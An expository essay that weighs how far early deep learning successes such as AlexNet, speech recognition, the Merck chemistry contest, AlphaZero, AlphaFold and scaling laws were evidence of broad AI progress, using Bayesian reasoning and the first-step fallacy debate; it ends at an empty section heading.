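# Early deep learning successes as evidence of broad and compounding AI progress

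## What one success can tell us about the next

Deep learning trains a many-layered neural network to do a task from examples, without hand-written rules for the task. The idea goes back decades, but it stayed at the margins of artificial intelligence until 2012. That autumn, a deep-learning system from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with little more than half the runner-up's error rate. Some observers took this as the start of improvement across AI, while others saw it as progress only in image recognition.

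One newspaper article from that November already contained most of the later argument. Markoff (2012), in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, reported startling gains in computer vision, speech recognition and the search for drug molecules. He raised the prospect of robots replacing workers, and he quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, saying that the approach "scales beautifully". He also noted that some computer scientists of the 1960s had thought workable artificial intelligence was ten years away, and that a wave of AI start-ups had collapsed in the 1980s. A careful reader therefore knew of a handful of successes, the scientists' great excitement, and the field's poor record of judging its own prospects. What should that reader have inferred about the fields where nobody had tried the method yet?

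### What won, and how anyone could tell

A neural network consists of simple units, or "neurons", in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers *x*, multiplies each by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

In AlexNet, *f* replaced negative sums with zero. A network is "deep" if it has more than one layer between the input and the output. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet as having eight layers of adjustable weights, 650,000 neurons and 60 million adjustable numbers.

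Training is the search for good values of those numbers. The program feeds in a labelled photograph, compares the network's output with the label, and uses backpropagation to work out how the error depends on each weight. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with more photographs. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which took five or six days on two graphics chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in such a run. It already mattered in 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

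A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing systems. In the ImageNet contest, each system sorted 150,000 unseen photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the true label was not among the system's five best guesses.

A breakthrough is a result that beats the earlier trend in its field by a margin that specialists did not expect. The earlier trend is hard to measure for AlexNet's 2012 win, because ImageNet had only two previous years of results. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the win at three years of progress at the previous rate if the raw error is plotted, four if its logarithm is plotted and six if its reciprocal is. Two years of results are too few to show which plot is right. There is better evidence that specialists were surprised. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who had been one of the sceptics,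 recalled in Communications of the ACM that before 2012 the mainstream of his field did not believe neural networks could compete with hand-designed methods.

### Breadth, pace and power

People who draw large conclusions from a success like this one tend to treat three claims as one: that AI will improve in many fields, that the improvement will speed up, and that AI will change the world. Each could be true without the others, and they need different evidence.

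A technique can succeed in many fields without progress speeding up. A 2017 article in MIT Technology Review pointed out that all of deep learning rests on backpropagation, which Hinton and two colleagues had set out in a 1986 paper, and suggested that the field might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. If that is right, and an old technique became usable once chips and datasets had grown large enough, it would succeed in one field after another within a few years. Someone who only counted these successes could not tell whether progress was accelerating or an old technique was working through a backlog of problems.

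Hinton told Markoff that researchers need only make the networks bigger and faster and they will get better. He was predicting that continued investment would bring continued improvement. The claim that progress is accelerating is stronger, because it means the rate of improvement is itself rising, and supporting it takes a series of results over several years. Microsoft's speech software, another of the 2012 successes, went from getting one word in four or five wrong to one in seven or eight, which the company's head of research called the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979. This is a single improvement, so it can't show whether the rate of improvement was rising.

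AI can also progress quickly in one field without progressing in many. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. Two years earlier, no program had come close to beating a professional. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treated the result as evidence about both speed and generality. Yudkowsky was arguing against the economist Robin Hanson, who, as Yudkowsky understood him, expected AI to need so much accumulated knowledge for each field that no single system could advance quickly in many fields at once. But AlphaGo Zero had become stronger after discarding centuries of human Go knowledge.

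This is a good argument about speed, and it counts somewhat against the view that accumulated expertise is always indispensable. It is a much weaker argument about breadth. In Go, a program can regenerate the lost knowledge by playing millions of games against itself, and it is about equally likely to win whether or not anything similar works in medicine or law. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI. Earlier simple, general computing tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, also beat people at particular jobs in many fields without amounting to general intelligence.

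Power is further off still, as the drug-molecule result of 2012 illustrates. The pharmaceutical company Merck gave contestants 15 data sets on molecules, each molecule described by thousands of structural features, and asked them to predict how the molecules would behave in laboratory tests. Hinton's students won. Ma, Sheridan and colleagues report in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships* that the winning entry raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The result is evidence of breadth, but *Deep Learning as an Opportunity in Virtual Screening* (2014) cautioned that the contest data did not match what drug companies hold in size or character, and that an effect on drug discovery remained to be shown. Better predictions help chemists decide which experiments to run first, but the experiments and clinical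 trials still have to be done.

### How much a second win should count

For breadth, at least, the inference has a standard form. Let one hypothesis be that the method is general, and the rival that it is a trick for one field. The odds form of Bayes' theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) presents it, then gives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | general) / P(evidence | trick)

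The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other does. All the numbers that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works.

| Evidence so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds, general to trick | Probability that the method is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The image contest | about 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
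| A win in an unrelated field | 6 | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| A win in another unrelated field | 6 | 36 to 4 | 90% |

The second row treats the image contest as weak evidence, even though that contest started the discussion, because somebody wins something every year. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by finding phrases in its database that were statistically similar to the clue, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. An observer who generalised from one spectacular win would have backed Watson's technique that year and a quite different one the next. A technique that works in only one field will still win there, and the observer hears about it because it won. The unusual margin in the image contest should arguably count for a little, but a ratio of 1.5 would give 27%, which changes nothing important.

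People disagree most about the starting odds. Neural networks had already raised high hopes in the 1980s and fallen short of them. AlexNet's design also included assumptions about pictures, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together, as one would expect of a method suited to only one field. Someone who starts at 1 to 50 for these reasons reaches only 42% after the same two further wins. Bayes' theorem lets the two sides agree on how far a given result should move them both, though it does not settle whose starting odds were right.

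The Merck contest is the best candidate for a real result in 2012 that deserved a ratio like six. A technique suited only to photographs would not be expected to do well in it. Chemists had used neural networks widely in the 1990s and then dropped them for better methods, so deep learning won in a field where the approach had already been abandoned. The students entered at the last minute, with no specific knowledge of how the molecules bind to their targets. Deep learning usually needs large data sets, and theirs were small. The head of Kaggle, which ran the contest, told Markoff that deep learning would not have been expected to win on such data.

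The margin was modest, and the winning entry combined a deep network with two other methods. But Ma and colleagues, who include the student who submitted the entry, judged the network to be the major contributor. They wrote that in ten years they had seldom seen any method beat the standard one so consistently by that much. In their later tests, deep networks alone beat the standard method on most of the data sets.

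The chemistry result also narrows down which parts of the method carry over to other problems. Assumptions about neighbouring pixels don't help with a list of chemical features, but the rest of the method still worked: several layers, backpropagation, graphics chips, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot rely on accidental patterns. The abstract of a 2012 conference talk, *Dropout*, reports that dropout led to new records in both object recognition and predicting molecular activity. So the observer should have become more confident in these shared parts, but hardly more confident in the particular network that won ImageNet.

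### What weakens the calculation

The table multiplies by six twice, which is valid only if the two further fields are unrelated to each other as well as to the first. In 2011, a neural network from a Swiss laboratory identified German traffic signs with 99.46% accuracy, ahead of the best of 32 human participants at 99.22%. Traffic sign recognition and ImageNet both involve labelling still pictures, so once a method has succeeded at one, it is likely to succeed at the other under either hypothesis. If the second further win in the table came from a field closely related to the first and deserved a ratio of two, the final figure would be 75% instead of 90%.

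Philosophers discuss this as the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more than similar evidence does, other things being equal. Claveau and Grenier tested it in formal models in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Two positive reports always confirmed the hypothesis more when the sources could go wrong for separate reasons than when they shared a single bias. If a shared source is biased towards "yes", its second "yes" adds nothing because it would have come anyway. But checking two different consequences of the hypothesis did not always confirm it more than checking the same one twice, and Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb.

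The chemistry contest was more like the image contest than it sounds. Photographs, speech and molecules all came as large collections of examples with known right answers, and the task was to predict the answers for new examples. The wins of 2012 therefore supported the claim that deep learning worked generally across pattern recognition with labelled data, but they were almost no evidence about tasks without known right answers, such as running a laboratory or planning a project.

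Researchers also tend to enter the contests they think their method can win, which makes its record better than it deserves. The choice of tasks matters even when nobody intends to favor a method. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several widely used benchmarks that swapping some test tasks for others can considerably change which method looks best. This is less of a concern for the Merck result, since nobody would have picked that data set to make a neural network look good.

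Unreported failures distort this inference the most. Suppose a general method wins a new contest 60% of the time and a trick wins 10% of the time. Each win then multiplies the odds that the method is general by six. A loss has a probability of 40% if the method is general and 90% if it is a trick, so each loss multiplies those odds by 4/9. An observer who starts at 20% and hears of two further wins puts the probability that the method is general at 90%. If three other teams tried the method elsewhere, lost and didn't report it, the right figure is 44%. Losing teams have little reason to write up their results, and the observer usually cannot know how many there were.

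The best protection against all this is to name the next test before anyone knows the result. Researchers did so in 2012, at the workshop where the Toronto group presented AlexNet. Malik, who was there, remembers a debate about whether success at labelling whole pictures would extend to finding the separate objects within them, and whether other groups could reproduce the result. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories, and within a year or two the answer to both questions was clearly yes. Because both questions were about vision, the answers settled the matter only for vision.

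People disagree about how likely the early successes made later ones, and they focus on different claims. Some hold that the early successes already showed a general method at work, so more successes could be expected. Others hold that success in one field is little evidence about the next, and that to think otherwise is to commit the first-step fallacy, which treats a limited early success as the first step on a continuous path to the final goal. A third group argues that the gains compound, because better AI helps to build better AI. Still others accept that AI's abilities will be broad but expect the world to change slowly, at the speed at which people and institutions can put those abilities to use.

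## The case that the first successes foretold the rest

One reason to expect many more successes after 2012 was that the winners in different fields had followed the same recipe: many layers, many examples, backpropagation and as much computing power as possible. The recipe required little knowledge of the field. When it beat methods that specialists had spent decades refining, the win was therefore evidence that the recipe itself worked, and researchers in every other field could try it too.

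The obvious reason to doubt this case is that neural networks had disappointed in the 1980s, and the people who made it had an explanation for that. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and vastly more computation than anyone had at the time. Jeffrey Dean, who later headed Google's research division, tells a similar story in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022). As a student in 1990, he wrote a thesis on training networks with 64 processors at once, convinced that they lacked only computing power. He was right that they needed more, but they needed about a million times what was available in 1990, and that began to arrive around 2008.

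This explanation implied two things that people could test, which matters because old failures are easy to explain in hindsight. The recipe should keep winning in new fields with little change, and it should keep improving as data and computing power grew.

### Speech, pictures and molecules

Speech recognition came first. Before deep learning, a leading system used a hidden Markov model to track which sounds were likely to follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model to score how well each short slice of audio matched each possible sound. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the Gaussian mixture model with a deep network. The groups began in 2009 with TIMIT, a small benchmark of recorded sentences, then moved to five much larger tasks. The error rates below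 are percentages of words, except for Bing, where they are percentages of sentences.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Old method | Deep network | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard phone calls, test set 1 | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
| Switchboard phone calls, test set 2 | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16% |
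| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 7% |

The network outperformed the old method every time, but by very different amounts. Someone who knew only the Switchboard results would have expected a much larger improvement on broadcast news than the network achieved. On Google Voice Input, the network did better even though the old method had much more training data.

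Two details support the argument more than the size of the gains does. The Microsoft researchers took the training recipe they had developed for Bing voice search and applied it unaltered to Switchboard, which has longer conversations and over ten times as much training data. The recipe produced its largest improvement there. The networks also did better with less human preparation of the sound. Engineers normally reduced the audio to a few nearly independent numbers, because Gaussian mixtures could not handle anything richer. On TIMIT, the best network that used these numbers got 22.4% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 20.7% for the best network that used a less processed version.

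The networks still relied on the field's existing expertise, however. They worked alongside the hidden Markov model and learned from labels that the old systems supplied. Hinton and colleagues expected the gap between the networks and the old systems to keep growing for some time. Two years later, in *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Maas, Qi and colleagues (2014) called deep networks a central component of nearly all the leading systems. In 2016 Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.8% on the second Switchboard test set, against 5.9% for professional transcribers. Most modern systems also do without the hidden Markov model and use one network trained to turn sound into text.

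In the 2012 ImageNet contest, AlexNet's error rate was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The runner-up averaged the predictions of several classifiers trained on hand-designed image features. AlexNet also averaged predictions, from seven networks, two of which were first trained on a larger collection of 15 million photographs. A single network scored 18.2%, so averaging and the extra photographs account for about three of the eleven points between first and second place.

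AlexNet had more knowledge of its field built in than the recipe requires. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning each slid the same small filters across the whole picture, so a pattern learned in one place could be recognised anywhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues also enlarged their training set by a factor of 2,048 by cropping and mirroring the pictures, on the assumption that a mirrored picture of a cat still shows a cat. Without this step, the network memorised its training examples too closely. They argued that such assumptions were needed because even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem, so prior knowledge had to make up for the missing data. On that view, a field with enough data would need less prior knowledge.

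The size of AlexNet's jump is a separate matter from how far its method would spread. AI Impacts got its three, four or six years of extra progress from a short calculation. The winning error fell 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AI Impacts puts AlexNet's error at 16.4%, the figure without the extra photographs, which is a further drop of 9.4 points. At 2.4 points a year, that is nearly four years of progress in one year, or about three more than the trend would have given. The same calculation gives four extra years with the logarithm of the error and six with the reciprocal. All three figures fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a large discontinuity.

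A trick that exploits a peculiarity of photographs could produce a twenty-year jump and never work on anything else. A general method could also bring only a modest improvement to each field, as deep learning did in broadcast news. A large jump mainly shows that the specialists had overlooked something. It also leads other people to try the method, which may be the main way AlexNet's margin helped the rest of AI. By 2015, deeper networks had cut the ImageNet error by another factor of three, close to human performance on still pictures. The annual contest ended in 2017.

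The Merck chemistry contest was won by a smaller margin but is better evidence for the recipe. According to *Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (2014), all competitors had the same descriptions of the molecules and the same training data, so the winners' advantage came from how their programs learned. George Dahl, who led the winning team, had also helped train the first successful deep networks for speech.

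Ma and colleagues later examined which parts of the method produced the improvement. A network with a single hidden layer of 12 neurons, about the size chemists had used in the 1990s, only matched the standard method, which averages many decision trees. The improvement came with larger networks that could take in thousands of chemical features at once, and with dropout, which helped stop them memorising the training data. One fixed group of settings beat the standard method on 13 of the 15 contest data sets, and was also useful on other data sets that had not been used to choose it. The recipe's supporters would predict these results. But tabular data like Merck's remained difficult for deep learning in general. Ten years after the contest, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, found that methods based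 on decision trees were still ahead on medium-sized tables.

### Translation, Go and proteins

Early neural translation systems were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left out part of the sentence. On large data sets they did worse than phrase-based systems, which combine translations of short word sequences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes the system that changed this. Eight layers processed the source sentence and eight more generated the translation, using an attention mechanism to draw on the relevant source words. In human ratings of isolated simple sentences translated between English and French, Spanish or Chinese, the new system made about 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system. The same implementation worked for all these languages without language-specific adjustments.

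Some parts of Google's 2016 translation system came from other fields. The method for splitting rare words into pieces came from Google's work on Japanese and Korean speech recognition, and the shortcut connections that made it possible to train so many layers had recently succeeded in image recognition. By 2016, an advance in one field could become a component in another within a year or so, which would not happen if each field's success depended on a separate trick. General-purpose language models have since overtaken dedicated translation systems. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues found them ahead in most language pairs in the field's 2024 evaluation, in a report subtitled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

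Games let researchers test the recipe without human examples. The version of AlphaGo that beat a world champion in 2016 first studied millions of moves by human experts. Science News reported in *The newest AlphaGo mastered the game with no human input* that AlphaGo Zero, which had no such examples, beat that version by 100 games to none. People still dispute how much this implies outside Go, but DeepMind soon tested the approach on other board games.

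Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a slightly simplified version of the same program. Its network looks at a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a forecast *v* of the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. A search uses both to play out promising continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, *π*. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network's weights *θ* to reduce

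(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the real result, and the second shrinks as the network's immediate choice of move gets closer to the choice it makes after searching. The last term, with a small constant *c*, keeps the weights from growing too large. None of the terms is specific to a particular game.

Go suits such a network because a pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board, and the board can be turned around without changing the game. Chess has neither property, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can act across the whole board. For AlphaZero, DeepMind dropped the tricks that relied on Go's symmetry and used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training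 and the leading shogi program after less than two. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. The short training times depended on 5,000 specialised chips playing games in parallel, but AlphaZero used none of the methods that chess programmers had refined over decades.

Although DeepMind used the same training method for all three games, it trained a separate network for each. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. A person who heard in 2017 that one program had mastered three games could easily have missed this. The leading Go programs have been far stronger than any human since then, although Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats one of the best by leading it into odd positions, and human amateurs have copied the trick.

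AlphaFold 2 is the most impressive of these successes, and it fits the argument least well. Biologists had tried for 50 years to predict a protein's folded shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Every two years they hold a blind test called CASP, using proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the 2020 test AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

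DeepMind got this result with a network designed for proteins, and Jumper and colleagues wrote that they had built physical and biological knowledge into it. The program compares a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, because parts that touch each other tend to evolve together. Some of its layers work on triangles of points, because three distances can form a triangle only if none exceeds the sum of the other two. *Starting at Go* calls machine learning the final and most important ingredient, added to statistical ideas that biologists had already developed. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that deep learning helps in yet another field, but it gives little reason to think that deep learning can do so without specialists.

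In 2024 Abramson, Adler and colleagues presented the next version, AlphaFold 3, which moved some way towards the simpler recipe. It relies less on a protein's evolutionary relatives and generates the positions of atoms directly, with a technique best known from image generators. It also handles DNA and drug-like molecules. Biologists now use predicted structures routinely, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

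### Why one recipe might fit many fields

Before deep learning, vision researchers wrote programs to detect edges and textures, and speech researchers wrote others to extract the useful frequencies from sound. These hand-made features accounted for most of the difference between fields, and they did not transfer from one field to another. A deep network learns its own features. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that AlexNet's first layer had learned to detect edges at various angles and patches of colour, which nobody had programmed it to do. The speech networks appear to have learned to cancel out differences between speakers. The same training procedure produced different knowledge in each field, so people no longer had to supply it.

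Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued for the same conclusion from history in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that the lesson of 70 years of AI research is that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge of the problem into their systems. This initially helped and was satisfying, but progress then stalled, and simpler methods that relied on search or learning overtook these systems as computers became cheaper. Researchers find the lesson bitter because it devalues their expertise.

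Sutton's claim concerns the long run, and AlphaFold 2 shows that expertise can be decisive in a given year. In his reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks added that people were still part of the process, having moved their ingenuity from designing features to designing networks, such as those that use convolution. Sutton also chose cases in which the general method had already won. His essay explains well why one recipe could succeed in many fields, but it gives no way to predict when that recipe will succeed in the next one.

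The independent writer Gwern Branwen went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay prompted by GPT-3. OpenAI had trained that model, which has 175 billion adjustable numbers, only to predict the next fragment of text, but it could also translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input. Gwern argues that a model can at first reduce its errors by learning which letters and words are common, and then by learning grammar. The remaining errors are in places where a good guess depends on knowing facts, following an argument or understanding what a character wants. He concludes that a large enough model under enough pressure to predict will pick up such abilities, because nothing else will reduce its error further.

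If Gwern is right, a single trained system can do many kinds of tasks, whereas AlphaZero had shown only that researchers could train a new narrow system for each task. No result from 2012 gave direct evidence that a single system could be this broad, so people who say the early successes foretold today's general-purpose models overstate what those successes showed.

### The same curve in different fields

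Hinton said in 2012 that bigger networks would do better. Eight years later, researchers at OpenAI measured how much better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and plotted their loss, a measure of how badly each one predicts the next fragment of text. The points fell close to a power law:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α

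Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *N₀* is a constant fitted to the data, and *α* was about 0.076. Doubling the model's size multiplies the loss by 2 to the power of −0.076, or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5%. A tenfold increase reduces the loss by about 16%. The loss followed laws of the same form for the amount of data and the amount of training compute, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

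Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, then asked whether this was a fact about language. They trained the same kind of network to predict images, video, mathematical problems and combinations of pictures and text. With one added constant, the same formula fitted all of them:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

The variable *x* can stand for model size, data or compute. *L∞* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because the data are partly unpredictable. The constants differed between fields, so extra compute helped more with some kinds of data than with others. But the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate in every field.

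This is the best quantitative support for the view that the recipe is general. It is hard to explain why images and text would respond to extra compute in the same way unless the response depends more on the method than on the data. However, in every experiment the network predicted the next piece of some abundant data, so the curves do not cover tasks that lack such data. Nor can researchers tell from a lower loss which new abilities the model will have. The formula also describes diminishing returns. Each further 16% reduction in loss requires a model ten times as large, so steady progress along the curve requires rapid growth in computing power.

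Later work kept the power law but corrected the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text. It used about the same amount of compute as Gopher and did better on nearly every test. Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the disagreement to the first study's use of small models and the way it counted their size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found an error in one of DeepMind's three estimates, but their corrected figures still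 supported equal growth. The general shape of the power law has held up under repeated checks, but the specific constants are much less reliable.

### From translation to almost everything

A sceptic can object that "the recipe" is too vague to be proved wrong. The speech networks, AlexNet, the translation system and AlphaZero had quite different designs, and what they shared (layers, backpropagation and a lot of data) is compatible with almost any design. At first, researchers were not sure which ingredients mattered. The speech groups began by pretraining their networks one layer at a time, which seemed essential. Hinton and colleagues soon concluded that most of the gain came from other sources, and when Ma and colleagues tried pretraining on the Merck data, it made the results slightly worse.

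The transformer answers much of this objection, because it is one specific design. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a better way to translate. Google's 2016 system read a sentence word by word. In a transformer, every word looks at every other word at once. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

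new representation = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

The number *d* is the length of the lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a trained network can give "trophy" a large weight when it updates "it". The network learns to do this from data, without any rules of grammar in the formula. The transformer scored 28.4 for overlap with human translations on a standard English-to-German test, up from the 24.17 that Wu and colleagues had reported for a single model the year before.

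The formula also works on images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut photographs into small squares and gave them to a transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. The transformer scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but overtook them after pretraining on up to 300 million. AlexNet's designers had built assumptions about images into their network to make up for missing data. Their reasoning implied that enough data would make those assumptions unnecessary, and it did.

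In 2022 Dean listed images, video, speech and protein folding among the areas where transformers had proved useful. GPT-3 is a transformer, and so are the general-purpose language models that followed it. AlphaFold 2 relies on a specialised form of attention. Decision trees had kept their lead over deep learning longest on tables, but Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on millions of artificial tables, and it beat tree-based methods on real ones with up to 10,000 rows.

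The transformer's spread is the clearest case of a success that foretold others, but it does not show that the design is uniquely good. Once it had become the standard choice, companies built software and chips around it, and researchers tried it before other designs. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) gave convolutional networks a similar amount of training compute and found that they matched transformers at recognising images. Several designs might have spread as widely with the same investment, in which case some of the credit given to the transformer belongs to the recipe.

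### One discovery, or many?

In October 2018, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's operations in China, cautioned against expecting too much from AI. Quartz's *There's only been one AI breakthrough* reports his view that deep learning was the only breakthrough in the field's 70-year history, and that the headlines about cancer diagnosis, chess and Go described uses of it. "There was one discovery and lots of applications built on that discovery," he said, and he did not foresee a renaissance with a stream of new discoveries.

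Lee did not doubt that deep learning was broad, but he questioned whether its successes should be counted as separate breakthroughs. Someone who treats Go, translation and medical imaging as three breakthroughs in a few years will expect breakthroughs to keep arriving at that pace. If they are three uses of one breakthrough, they show that the method works widely but are almost no evidence of when the next such method will appear. Observers also learn less from each further success, because someone already 95% sure that a method is general has little left to learn from another, however spectacular.

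This describes the years from 2012 to 2018 well. Whether it also works as a forecast depends on how one classifies the transformer, which was already 16 months old when Lee spoke. If it was a second breakthrough, Lee had overlooked it. But the transformer is still a many-layered network trained by backpropagation, and if that makes it another application, then his one discovery has gone on to produce GPT-3 and most of the general-purpose AI since, and an "application" need not be modest. Lee seems to have pictured a fixed stock of problems that deep learning would work through. The scaling laws suggested instead that the method could take on harder problems as people scaled it up. Its past successes cannot settle whether those include the problems it had not yet touched.

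## The case that success in one field shows little about others

The same argument arose in machine translation long before the field adopted neural networks. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised a conference on the subject in 1952, reviewed its first decade in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962). Progress was rapid at first. By 1952, word-for-word substitution could turn Russian scientific papers into text that an English-speaking expert could usually understand with time and effort. Researchers then solved thousands of smaller problems, such as how to handle idioms and fit a dictionary into a small memory. Bar-Hillel nevertheless concluded that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

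Bar-Hillel pointed to phrases such as "slow neutrons and protons", where grammar does not settle whether the protons are slow too. An expert reader usually knows from background knowledge that the text does not state. Bar-Hillel could not conceive of a computer having anything equivalent. Bigger dictionaries and better grammatical analysis had produced the early progress in machine translation, but they did not supply that knowledge, so ten more years of the same progress would not have solved the problem.

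For decades, Bar-Hillel seemed right that machines would never resolve ambiguities that require background knowledge. Macklovitch, a translation specialist, still agreed with him in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996). But neural networks eventually picked up enough background knowledge from large amounts of text to resolve most such ambiguities. Bar-Hillel had mentioned machines that learn, but only to call speculation about them premature at best. Both the early successes of the 1950s and the impasse that followed were poor guides to progress in the decades after them.

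### The monkey and the moon

Bar-Hillel called the optimists' mistake the "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned it into a general objection to AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), quotes Dreyfus's 2012 definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum that ends in AI, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

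A program can succeed at a limited task while lacking something that the final goal requires. The missing ability may be very hard to add, and the limited task may never reveal that difficulty. Early success at the limited task therefore does not guarantee success at the final goal.

That much is sound. But people often go further and conclude that an early success is no evidence at all, which does not follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road to general AI has ten stretches. There is a 50% chance that the whole road is clear and a 50% chance that one stretch, equally likely to be any of the ten, is impassable. Researchers who have got through *n* stretches should then put the probability of a clear road at

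P(clear) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − n/10))

This gives 53% after one stretch, 67% after five and 91% after nine. The first step is evidence, but very weak evidence.

Sceptics can reply that an obstacle is more likely in some places than in others. Dreyfus thought it was common sense, the everyday understanding that people use without noticing. If the only possible obstacle is on the last stretch, then nine successes in a row leave the probability of an obstacle at 50%, because all nine would have happened whether or not it existed. So the two sides disagree mainly about where an obstacle would show up. Someone who expects trouble with common sense should be impressed by success on a good test of it, but not by success in image recognition.

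The comparison to a monkey climbing trees makes the argument look stronger than it is. Climbing trees contributes nothing to building a rocket, whereas GPT-3, like AlexNet, was a many-layered network trained with backpropagation on graphics chips. Nobody could have been sure in 2012 that later systems would build on these methods, but the comparison assumes that early work contributes nothing to the final goal, which is the point in dispute.

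### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

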